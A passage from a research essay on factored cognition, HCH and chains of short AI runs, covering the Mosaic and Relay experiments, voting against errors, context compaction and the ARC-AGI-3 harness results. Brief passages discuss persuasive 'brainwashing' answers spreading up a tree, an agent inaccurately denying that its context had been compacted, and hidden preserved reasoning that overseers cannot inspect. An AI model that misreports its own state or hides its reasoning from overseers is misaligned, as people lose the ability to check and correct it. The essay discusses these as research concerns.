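A finite budget answers the objection about fixed points. In an endless tree, a brainwashing answer V could count as HCH's answer even though no copy had a reason to write it, because each copy got it from the next. In a finite tree, some copy has to come up with V. But one copy out of a billion might do so by accident, or while searching hard for something persuasive, and V could then spread to every copy above it. So a finite budget makes HCH's answers well defined, but not necessarily good. Christiano thinks that the more guarded the person is about what they read and ask, the less capable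 the system becomes, but the more likely it is to reflect what they want.

The commenter who asked how the chain ends was not satisfied. He said that if everyone had to ask smaller questions than the one they received, the result would be the answer the person would have reached alone, just sooner. That would still be very useful for an agent with limited running time, but critics of HCH mostly doubt that the tree would do even this well.

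### The factored cognition hypothesis

*Factored cognition* is Ought's name for breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks that people can do without knowing the big picture. HCH(h, t) denotes a tree in which every copy is the person h and works for a time t. The strong form of the factored cognition hypothesis is that for some person h and some short time t, such as an hour, a large enough tree could answer very hard questions as well as a far longer deliberation. The commenter who introduced this notation considers it unclear whether any such person exists.

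Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published on the institute's site, that he could not see one consistent choice of all the details for which the whole scheme works. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer seemed to resolve it but make others worse. This can happen with message length. Long messages let the copies share more of what they understand, but also leave more room for harmful persuasion. A defender therefore cannot allow long messages to answer a capability objection and then forbid them to answer a safety objection.

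The more specific objections are about what a short run can hold, how to find the right way to divide the deliberation, and how badly real organizations do similar work.

#### Understanding that takes too long to acquire

A scientist may need a week to absorb what others have discovered about a problem. If scientists lived for a week, each would spend it reading and then vanish, and the next would start again. One critic of HCH compares its members to alchemists, who also passed on a summary of what they had learned and still made little progress, although each of them had about thirty years. He expects thirty minutes to be far worse. But he thinks a week might be enough, if the copies could learn the essentials in a day or two and use the remaining time to add something. (The alchemists are a mixed example for his case, since chemistry eventually grew out of alchemy without anyone living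 much longer.)

Defenders reply that no single copy needs to hold all the knowledge. Suppose a theory says that reality is the only thing that satisfies two conditions, A and B. One copy can deal with A and another with B, and messages can refer to "the theory that satisfies A and B" even if no copy understands both. For calculus, people can write down all the definitions and rules, and a group can apply them one at a time. On this view, a mathematician's intuition is a fast way of reaching conclusions that the group could also reach slowly. Defenders ask critics to name a kind of understanding that a group could not divide up this way.

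The reply is convincing for knowledge that someone has already made explicit, but much weaker for inventing the concepts. A group that can follow the rules of calculus might never have thought to define a derivative, and someone who has spent years on problems about motion is more likely to think of it than someone who has spent fifteen minutes.

Another defence of HCH is that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. The argument starts from a guess that a person with an IQ of 180, who knows only arithmetic, could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. (Mathematicians took over 350 years to prove it.) A further assumption is that someone with an IQ of 160 would need 100 years to make the progress the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion.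 Nobody knows whether these ratios are roughly right. Even if they are, the argument is about one person who lives for two billion years and remembers their earlier work. It would support HCH only if the tree could replace that memory, which is the point in dispute.

People also have skills they can use but can't explain, such as telling whether a sentence in their native language sounds natural. Copies of a person have these skills too, but can apply them only to inputs that fit into one run. Christiano's extreme example is a brain that encodes a random function. His side accepts that the tree can't extract such a skill, and asks instead whether the tree could develop an equally good way of dealing with the data if nobody had the skill to begin with.

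#### Finding the right division

One analysis of factored cognition judges a way of dividing a problem by the length of the answers to its sub-questions. In a good division, the sub-questions may be hard, but their answers are short. For example, a chess player could ask an assistant to think about a position for an hour, but the assistant might come up with dozens of half-formed ideas that no short message could convey. If the player instead asks how good it would be to move the bishop to a certain square, the answer may be "That move is terrible."

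The same analysis gives the example of a 900,000-line program. If three teams can each write 300,000 lines and need to know only a few facts about the others' parts, the whole program takes little more work than three separate programs of that size. It would take far more work if it were not divided, because every line could interact with all the others.

A reader of the analysis objected that companies don't know in advance how many lines they will need or where the boundaries should be. For example, a pizza chain that wants a mobile app can obviously split the work into iPhone and Android versions, but if the Android team ignores the iPhone team, its job gets harder because it can't copy their design. The author conceded that people often can't see how to divide a topic well until they have thought about it a lot. This is a serious problem for HCH, because the copy at the top has to make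 the most important division after only fifteen minutes with a question it may not understand.

Another critic compares factored cognition to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving the room. In an ordinary meeting, someone may say nothing for an hour, then speak up when a colleague suggests an idea that the quiet person tried last week without success. He thinks a mind works similarly, with much of its knowledge going unused until something makes it relevant. A copy that has given its answer is no longer there to object when its knowledge becomes relevant. The follow-up questions of strong HCH only partly solve this, because the copy who asks has to suspect there is something to ask about.

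Defenders reply that the top copy can ask other copies how to divide the question, then ask further copies to criticize their suggestions. If two branches need each other's results, each can repeat the relevant work from the other. This is enormously wasteful, but that doesn't matter if the tree can be unlimited in size. They also argue that if a problem needs creative insight, the tree can generate huge numbers of random proposals and evaluate each one.

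The last reply replaces the problem of finding a good idea with the problem of recognising one. This helps if recognising a good idea is easier than finding one and can be divided well into small tasks. But a search through billions of proposals will also turn up some bad ones that look excellent. Christiano's side agrees that everything then depends on whether many copies, each seeing only a little, can evaluate a proposal securely.

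Ought considers a further safeguard, a command that turns the whole tree of workspaces into data for other copies to examine. These copies could look for mistakes that nobody noticed because each step seemed reasonable. But examining a huge tree is also hard and has to be split into small pieces. Ought points out that the system may not be able to do this until it already works well.

#### The record of real organizations

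In *Rant on Problem Factorization* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues from how people divide work in practice. Large organizations already split problems among thousands of capable people, yet they still fail at many things that more labour ought to solve. If dividing problems were easy, these organizations would presumably be much better at it.

One reply is that employees have their own aims, so they exaggerate their contributions, hide mistakes and compete for promotion. In a forum debate about HCH, one participant pointed out that nearly all economic theories of why organizations are inefficient depend on people having different interests. Copies of one person would have the same interests, so most of the inefficiency might disappear.

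The critic he was answering had worked at several start-ups of around 20 people, who mostly wanted the same thing and did not try to take credit for one another's work, but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. The critic concluded that finding out who contributed what is hard even when nobody is lying. He also expected copies to share ordinary human reflexes. A copy might unintentionally play down evidence against its own answer, and an answer that seems to have no evidence against it is more likely to be passed up the tree.

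A third participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates already trusted each other completely, but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed to each calculate the risk from their own activities and pay the others one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Most of the negotiating stopped, because the price gave them a quick way to tell each other how much risk an activity posed to the rest of the house.

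The reply was that HCH has unlimited labour, so it can carry out negotiations that would exhaust a household. It could even devote 99% of the copies to checking, planning and improving how the others work. The critic answered that HCH would have to design that supervision itself, and that this seemed about as hard as the problem the supervision was meant to solve.

How organizations have performed is good evidence about systems with limited budgets, where every meeting and check uses up part of the budget, even when the members share the same aims. It is weaker evidence about HCH of unlimited size, but nobody can build that, and any attempt to approximate it with AI models will also have a limited budget.

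### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tested tree-shaped division with a web application called Mosaic. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In six of them, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. A participant saw one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could either answer or split its question. In the second session, the group built five trees for five exam questions.

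Running the tree was itself difficult. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the workspaces, but this was harder than expected, so a program took over. The 90-second limit made people frantic. Ought came to prefer giving them more time to think and limiting how much text could enter or leave a workspace, for example to 400 characters. The participants also hadn't settled on the shared habits they needed, such as whether to use all the time allotted to a question or return what they couldn't use well.

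An exam question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, or about twelve times as long. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. To save time in later sessions, Ought added participants with full background information and no time limit, who directly answered the sub-questions least useful for testing whether division works. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

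These sessions measured the price of dividing a task that didn't need dividing. One person can keep a short passage in mind, so the groups had nothing to gain and a great deal to write down. Ought called the experiments exploratory and did not intend them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. (Relay, its sequential version, had the same status.)

The sessions were also tiny, taking up about 50 hours of participants' time in total, enough for at most 2,000 workspaces of 90 seconds each. The house search needs 88,000 runs, and a tree with ten levels and ten questions per person needs about a billion. Defenders of factored cognition say that nobody should expect a few dozen people to solve, for example, the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them has read. Ought seems to have agreed, because it was already planning to automate the splitting of questions and to reuse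 earlier answers.

This is a fair reply, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If only enormous trees are supposed to work, the failure of a small one doesn't count against the hypothesis. Ought chose tasks whose success would have been impressive but whose failure would not have shown that the idea was wrong. Language models have since made much larger trees feasible, and these provide better evidence.

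### Trees of language models

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried one of the earliest such trees on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarized short sections of a book, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. No run received more than a small part of the text. The final summaries were usually sensible, and a few were about as good as those by people who had read the book, but most were clearly worse, and many read like a list of events. Critics of factored cognition would predict some of these weaknesses. A run that summarizes the third chapter doesn't have the ending, so it may leave out a passing remark that explains it, and no later run can put that remark back.

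*Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, comes closer to strong HCH. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it often reasons poorly about text that barely fits. This method stores the long text in a programming environment instead of the context window, and the model writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and ask further runs of a model about the pieces. The model can go back to the original when a summary turns out to lack something, which the book-summarizing tree could not do.

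The method helped most when the text was far too long for the model's context window, or when the answer depended on nearly every line of it. The model often did better on short texts by reading them directly. The trees in the main experiments were only one level deep, because the runs that answered sub-questions could not be split further into sub-questions of their own. The experiments are therefore good evidence for using pointers and for dividing up a large amount of reading, but they provide little evidence about whether a deep tree could replace long thought about a short question.

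A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it uses more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by giving both the same tools and comparable amounts of computation. They compared one agent with several kinds of team, including agents that worked separately, agents that talked to each other, and agents under a coordinator. Teams with a coordinator did much better than a single agent at financial analysis, where members can research different aspects of a company and report back. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent on a planning task set in a Minecraft-like world. Each action in that task changes which materials are available for the next, so the members could do little independently, and they used part of their computation on messages. Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good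 at the task.

These results fit the distinction between total computation and serial depth. They show that, for a fixed budget, dividing the work can make the answer worse. They don't refute the factored cognition hypothesis, because the teams were small and an unlimited tree could use as many messages as it needed.

*FRACTAL* (Dan and Taliyan, 2026) is a theoretical proposal mainly about communication overhead. It describes a tree of teams, each with three to five AI agents, which is weak HCH with a committee in place of each person. Each team makes proposals, criticizes them, chooses one and hands out parts of the work to further teams of the same kind. A new team receives a written contract with its goal and limits, but never sees the discussion that led to it. Teams on the same level can't communicate, and a team reports a problem upwards only if something has broken the contract.

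Let k be the number of agents in a team, r the number of rounds, and n the number of teams to which each team delegates. In a free discussion every pair of agents exchanges messages, so the cost grows with k²r. In FRACTAL the agents make their proposals separately and two fixed evaluators criticize them, so the cost grows only with kr. For a tree of depth d, the total cost grows in proportion to

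nᵈ × k × r.

Making the tree deeper therefore adds much more computation than each team saves. With n = 10, each extra level multiplies the total computation by about ten.

Even the saving within a team is doubtful for teams as small as these. In Dan and Taliyan's example, a team of five uses 9,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with 16,500 for free discussion. But their formula includes only three critiques from each evaluator, while they describe the method as requiring three critiques of each proposal. With five proposals, the critiques would use 9,000 tokens instead of 1,800, bringing the total to 17,000, slightly more than for free discussion. Token use would still grow more slowly than in free discussion as teams got larger. Dan and Taliyan report no measurements and leave for future work the question of whether such a tree gives better answers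 than a single agent.

The result of such a comparison would depend on the task. Porting a program, which means rewriting it in another language or for another system while keeping its behaviour the same, is one of the easiest programming tasks to divide. The old code already has parts with known boundaries, so nobody has to decide how to split the work. It also specifies what each new part should do, and developers can run both versions on the same input to check whether the outputs match. Even a perfect port would therefore reveal little about how well copies would handle a question that nobody has yet worked out how to split.

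## Handing unfinished work from one short run to the next

A bounded agent can also work in a chain, where each run reads the previous run's notes, works for a while, and writes notes for the next. A chain can carry out reasoning that takes many sequential steps. Unlike the top copy in a tree, which has to divide a question it may not understand, a run in a chain only has to decide what the next run should do.

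### What the notes must contain

A programmer who takes over a half-finished program can see from the code what it does so far, but needs notes from earlier programmers to learn which approaches they gave up, why those approaches failed, which parts they tested, and what to do next. Without the reasons for a failure, the new programmer may waste a turn trying the same thing again, or avoid a good approach that failed only because of a typo.

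Reading the notes uses up part of the run. If a run lasts L minutes, reading takes r and writing takes w, then L − r − w minutes remain for new work. Suppose that runs last fifteen minutes and each adds half a minute of reading for its successors. Even if writing takes no time, the thirty-first run spends all fifteen minutes reading. The first thirty runs take seven and a half hours and produce just under four hours of new work, and no later run can add anything.

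If the runs keep their notes short enough to read in five minutes, each run has ten minutes for new work and the chain can continue indefinitely. A year of thinking then takes eighteen months. Short notes are enough for some very long computations, such as counting primes. The runs can also keep an archive, if each can tell which few pages it needs. But like Christiano's external memory, an archive doesn't help with problems that require considering more at once than one run can take in.

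### Ought's Relay experiment

Between September and November 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay, in which people worked on a problem one after another. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that are solved by writing a short program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. A second player, who had seen none of this work, then took over both for ten minutes, and so on until someone's program produced an answer that the website accepted.

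The programmer who had proposed the game expected the slowdown to depend on the length of a turn. Ten seconds each seemed impossible to him, and two weeks much easier than ten minutes. He also expected it to depend on the task. He thought that building the visible part of an app would take less than twice as long as usual, because the steps come in an obvious order. But he doubted that any number of ten-minute copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools. (He admitted that this was a little unfair, since it would take him a long time anyway.)

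The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for a combined 48 hours. They started 40 problems and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem, so many chains stopped before using as much time as one person might have needed.

Some chains went well. On a problem called Prize Strings, the players quickly built on each other's work and had the answer after three attempts. Another chain made thirteen attempts at a problem, but its final answer was wrong by about one part in a hundred million, which still counted as a failure. The longest chain had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. It made substantial progress, but one line of the code recorded the first digit of a number wrongly. The bug was still there when the last player finished, because nobody could understand such a large program and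 find the mistake in ten minutes.

One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when the notes described a self-contained task. For example, one problem needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players also began to label their notes so others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. In at least one document, they wrote a rule that certain turns should go entirely to organising information.

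Ought concluded only that Relay is probably less efficient than ordinary work for inexperienced players on Project Euler problems. It had not compared the two rigorously, and players might have improved with practice. The project's leader later said the experiment wasn't particularly informative about factored cognition, because nobody could tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had made it so hard. The count of four out of 40 is therefore weak evidence about chains in general. The 41-player chain is stronger evidence, because it had over four times as long as Ought thought one person would need for the hardest problems.

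### Short contributions that added up

Programmers have built working code from contributions just as short. *Microtask Programming*, by LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, describes CrowdCode, a system that gives each developer one small, self-contained job with a ten-minute limit. In their study, two small crowds completed 1,008 of these microtasks and produced 490 lines of code and 149 unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right output. New developers submitted their first microtask in less than 15 minutes, and every type of microtask took less than five minutes on average.

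In CrowdCode, a developer sees only a single function or test, so the descriptions of other functions have to contain whatever that developer needs to know about them. The system tracks unfinished work and creates the next tasks itself. If developers need something that doesn't exist yet, they write a name and description for it and leave the work to someone else.

Tests also make bugs much easier to find than they were in Relay. In an example from LaToza and colleagues, a developer is trying to find out why a drawing program won't move a shape. He notices that another function, which checks the shape's type, has returned "false" instead of "true". He enters the correct value without investigating that function, and the system turns his correction into a new test. The test fails, so the system assigns the repair to another developer, and no one has to understand the whole program.

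However, the client had already done the hardest part of dividing the work by specifying the main functions and data types before the crowd started, and the study didn't try to split up design or architecture. Developers could also ask each other questions in a chat, which an agent can't do once the earlier run has ended. The work was slow for 490 lines and their tests. At five minutes each, 1,008 microtasks take 84 hours, though the real total was somewhat lower. LaToza and colleagues want contributions from people who have ten minutes to spare and would otherwise contribute nothing, and they don't claim that microtasks make a team more productive.

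### How errors accumulate

If each step of a chain succeeds with probability p and any mistake ruins the final result, a chain of s steps succeeds with probability pˢ. At 99.9% reliability per step, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

One remedy is to have three runs attempt every step and pass on the majority answer. If each run errs with probability e, and the errors are independent, at least two of the three runs err with probability

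3e² − 2e³.

For e = 0.001 this is about three in a million, which raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps to about 99.7%. The chance of completing a million steps would still be only 5%, so a very long chain needs more votes per step.

Correlated errors limit what voting can do. If one step in 10,000 leads every run to the same wrong answer, adding voters won't correct the vote on that step. The chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly then can't exceed about 90%, and the chance of completing a million is practically zero. Copies of one agent that read the same notes are especially likely to make the same mistake.

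*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest test of voting so far. The test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks of different sizes must be moved from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole list of moves almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

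Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to fresh runs of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Each run received the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. These positions were the notes for the following step. For each step, the system kept starting runs until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

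1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and a required lead of k = 3, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a chain twice as long takes slightly more than twice as much computation. Meyerson and colleagues set k = 3 and completed all the moves without an error.

The formula also explains why each run made only one move. If a run makes m moves before the vote, its vote supports the right answer only if all m are right. The total cost rises by a factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹. If each move has a 99.9% chance of being right, this factor is about 2.7 for 1,000 moves per run and about 22,000 for 10,000.

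Errors were not fully independent. In a trial on 10,000 steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. But in the full experiment, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, at least when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers. The system therefore discarded long and badly formatted answers and tried again, which removed some of the shared errors, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

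The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The positions of the 20 disks fully describe the state of the work, so the notes are short and never grow. The steps are all alike, and each has one right answer, so the system can compare votes by checking whether they are identical. Most importantly, the prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one.

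Errors in planning are harder to correct by voting. Two good ideas for a proof may look completely different, and most runs may prefer a bad one. If a run is right only 40% of the time and the wrong answers agree, the vote with k = 3 is right only 23% of the time, which is worse than not voting. Meyerson and colleagues also had agents propose and vote on ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers. They call the results promising, but leave open whether every important problem can be divided into steps this small.

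### When a model's context fills up

A language model working on a long task is like a Relay player, because everything it can use has to fit into its context window. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) gives 200,000 tokens as a typical limit and about 10,000 as the length of an academic paper, so thirty papers would not fit. When the window fills, the surrounding software either deletes the oldest text or replaces everything with a model-written summary. Developers call the second method compaction. The model then works only from the summary, as if a new run had taken over with notes.

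Repeated compaction can lose the most important fact in a conversation. Waites imagines someone who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. By the time the person asks for betting tips, the summaries cover the sport but not the gambling problem, so the model no longer has the information that should stop it from giving them. Waites's remedy is to "pin" some documents by copying them unchanged into every new context. Someone still has to know which documents will matter, and Waites doesn't measure how well this works.

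A model may also be unable to tell that it is working from a summary. Waites asked an agent immediately after a compaction whether one had happened, and it said no. It could describe the summary in its context accurately, but said it was a briefing from the start of the conversation. The agent answered correctly after Waites added a line giving the number of compactions so far. Notes should therefore include a warning that they are incomplete, so that a later run doesn't treat a missing fact as evidence that there was nothing to report.

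#### Reasoning in fixed chunks

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, train a model to work within such a limit. The name refers to Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (which often contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continues from there. Training rewards only correct final answers and includes no instructions for writing notes, so the model has to learn to put whatever it will need near the end of each chunk.

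With five chunks, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters could reason for up to 24,000 tokens. On tests that were mostly competition mathematics, it did as well as or better than the same model trained to reason for the same length with nothing deleted. It also kept improving when it was allowed to reason for longer than in training, up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model stopped improving. The method saves a lot of computation on long reasoning because a language model compares each new token with everything in its context. Doubling the length of an uninterrupted line of reasoning roughly quadruples the computation needed for these comparisons, but doubling the number of chunks only doubles it. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 chip instead of 27. Below about 32,000 tokens, their method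 can be slower.

They also looked for a task on which the method would fail, and tested larger models, without the special training, on crosswords. On seven-by-seven grids, the method performed about as well as reasoning with the full context. On fourteen-by-fourteen grids it did worse, since the words found so far may not fit into the text that the model carries over. Mathematics suits short notes better, because a line of reasoning can often continue from its latest results.

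#### Erasing finished work

A fixed cut-off deletes old text whether or not the model still needs it. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, let the model decide what to erase. The model writes one marker when it starts a sub-problem, another before the answer and a third after it. The software then deletes the working and keeps the answer:

context + working + answer → context + answer.

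Sub-problems can contain further sub-problems, so the model can explore one possibility, record that it fails and erase the details before trying the next.

Yang and colleagues prove that this erasing rule is enough for any computation. If a Turing machine takes T steps and uses S cells of memory, a fixed model with the rule can reproduce the computation by writing a number of tokens proportional to T, while keeping its context within a length proportional to S. Without erasing, the context has to grow in proportion to T, which can be exponential in S.

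They tested the method on formulas such as "there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes some condition true." Deciding whether such formulas are true is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. For formulas with ten variables, the method cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. A small model trained with erasing got every test formula of this size right, compared with 73% for one trained without it.

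With PENCIL, the model still has to write out all T steps, but each token takes less computation to produce because the model compares it with a much shorter context. On long problems this can save a great deal of computation. The proof shows that a suitable model exists, not that training will find one. In the experiments, the model learned from examples generated by a known algorithm, so it was again carrying out a method somebody else had supplied. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes adding an external memory to PENCIL's erasing rule, which would let a model remove something from its context without losing it.

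#### A sequence of research agents

*Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* describes Engram, a system that searches for a new method by running one agent after another on the same research problem. Each agent stores its code, scores and logs in an archive. It also writes a short digest of what it tried, what failed and why, and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context, reads the digest and takes only what it needs from the archive.

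One problem was to copy a large dataset from one cloud data centre to many others as cheaply as possible. The obvious approach, looking for a cheap network that connects them all, gave a cost of $772 in one run. The next agent rewrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimization problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Its solution cost $1,104. A third agent tried and failed to improve on this, and reported that there were "no opportunities". A fourth agent read in the digest why the second agent's approach had seemed worth trying, simplified it and cut the cost to $644. A search that kept only the best-scoring program would have dropped that approach after the second agent.

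Over ten runs Engram averaged $662, compared with $706 for an earlier system in which a single agent works until its context is full. The best run reached $625, about the same as the $626 of a published human design. With a newer model, the average fell to $622. These figures come from one of Engram's developers. Every problem also had an automatic score, so a later agent could always check how good its predecessor's work was. A philosophical argument would have no such score.

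Passing on explanations can also do harm. In an experiment where people took turns improving a tool, passing on theories of how it worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they experimented less. The report of "no opportunities" might have had the same effect if the digest had contained nothing else. Notes are safer if they include the evidence for their conclusions, but that makes them longer.

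### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A result from September 2026 shows how much the method of handing on work can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gives results for OpenAI's model with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

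The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games Astra solved both ways, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

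ARC Prize describes the notes in the Standard harness as unusually precise and dense, written in a shorthand that Astra made up as it played. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" means changing the length of two coloured mechanisms in that order. Even so, the notes left out something that the model could use.

OpenAI had investigated the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had a record of its moves with brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to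 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest the same.

The two Astra scores can be used to compare ways of passing on work, but not to measure progress from one model to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%.

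The scores also don't show that written notes are a poor way to continue a task, because compaction is a way of writing notes and Astra came close to a perfect score with it. The Provider Adapter both keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, so ARC Prize's comparison can't separate their effects. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, which puts them at a disadvantage when a harness removes it. The Markovian Thinker suggests that a model trained to work from short notes might lose much less. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so a summary that is good enough for them may not be good enough for open-ended research.

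The Provider Adapter scores higher but is harder to oversee. A person can read the notes that pass between runs in the Standard harness and check them for mistakes, but even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

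## Reasoning steps that cannot be done in parallel

A chain of short runs can carry out a long line of reasoning, but it takes at least as long as the reasoning itself. If someone needs the answer sooner, copies of the agent have to divide the work and run at the same time. For some questions this hardly helps, however many copies there are. Theoretical computer science explains why fairly precisely, although part of the explanation rests on a conjecture.

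### What a longer computation can do

More running time provably lets an agent that works alone solve problems it otherwise could not. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first *time hierarchy theorem* in 1965. According to a slightly later version, for any reasonable time limit f(n) there is a yes-or-no problem that some Turing machine solves in about f(n) × log f(n) steps, but that no Turing machine solves in steps that grow more slowly than f(n). For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n².

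The proof uses the question "Does program M accept its own text within f steps?" Running M with a step counter answers it in slightly more than f steps. Suppose a much faster program, K, always gave the right answer. Then a program N could run K on whatever program it receives and give the opposite answer. N is nearly as fast as K, so it finishes within f steps. Now suppose N receives its own text. If N accepts, K must have answered "no", which is wrong because N accepted in time. If N rejects, K must have answered "yes", which is also wrong. Therefore, K can't exist.

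So a short run can't match a long one on every problem. But the problem in the proof is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show which ordinary questions need a long time. It also applies only to a single machine. In the opening example, 35,040 copies together perform a year's worth of steps in fifteen minutes. The theorem leaves open whether they could use that time to answer a question that takes one agent a year. That depends on the order in which the steps have to happen.

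### Serial depth

Suppose the agent has to add a million numbers. Alone, it needs 999,999 additions. If it can run enough copies of itself, half a million of them can each add one pair, then 250,000 can add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on until one number is left after 20 rounds. The copies perform as many additions as the single agent, but the longest chain of additions that depend on each other is only 20.

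Suppose the agent has to square 3, keep the remainder after dividing by 8,051, square that remainder, and continue for a million squarings. The first results are 9, 81, 6,561, 6,075 and 7,892. Each squaring needs the previous remainder, so a second copy of the agent has nothing useful to do. Nobody knows how to speed this up substantially with more copies when the divisor has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret. Cryptographers use such calculations to make puzzles that should take a set amount of time to solve, however many computers someone uses.

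Anyone who knows that 8,051 is 83 × 97 does have a shortcut. They can replace the enormous exponent with its remainder after division by 82 × 96, which reduces the work from a million squarings to a few dozen multiplications. A calculation can therefore look serial to one person but not to another who knows more about it.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines serial depth using circuits. A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, that each take at most two inputs. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. The serial depth of a problem is the smallest depth of any circuit that solves it. This is roughly the time the problem would take with one worker per gate.

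The definition only allows circuits of reasonable size, because an exponential number of workers could avoid doing the steps of almost any chain in order. For example, if a computation takes 1,000 steps and records one bit at each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts. A separate group of copies could check each transcript, with every step checked at the same time, and the group whose transcript has no mistakes would have the answer. This would be very fast, but it would need far more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe. If somebody supplies the right transcript, the method becomes practical because only one group is needed. This is one reason why verifying an answer can avoid limits that apply to finding one.

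HCH avoids the limit as a thought experiment, because it assumes that the tree can be exponentially large and that answers come back instantly, however long the chain of sub-questions below them. A tree that someone actually builds can't be that large, and its answers will take time to come back.

### P-completeness and an unproved belief

Computer scientists call a problem efficiently parallel if it belongs to the class NC, short for "Nick's class" after Nick Pippenger. A polynomial number of processors can solve such a problem in a number of rounds that grows only like some fixed power of log n. For an input of size one million, log n is about 20, so (log n)² is 400 rounds. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call every problem outside this class inherently serial. (They define the class with a different kind of circuit, but it comes to the same thing.)

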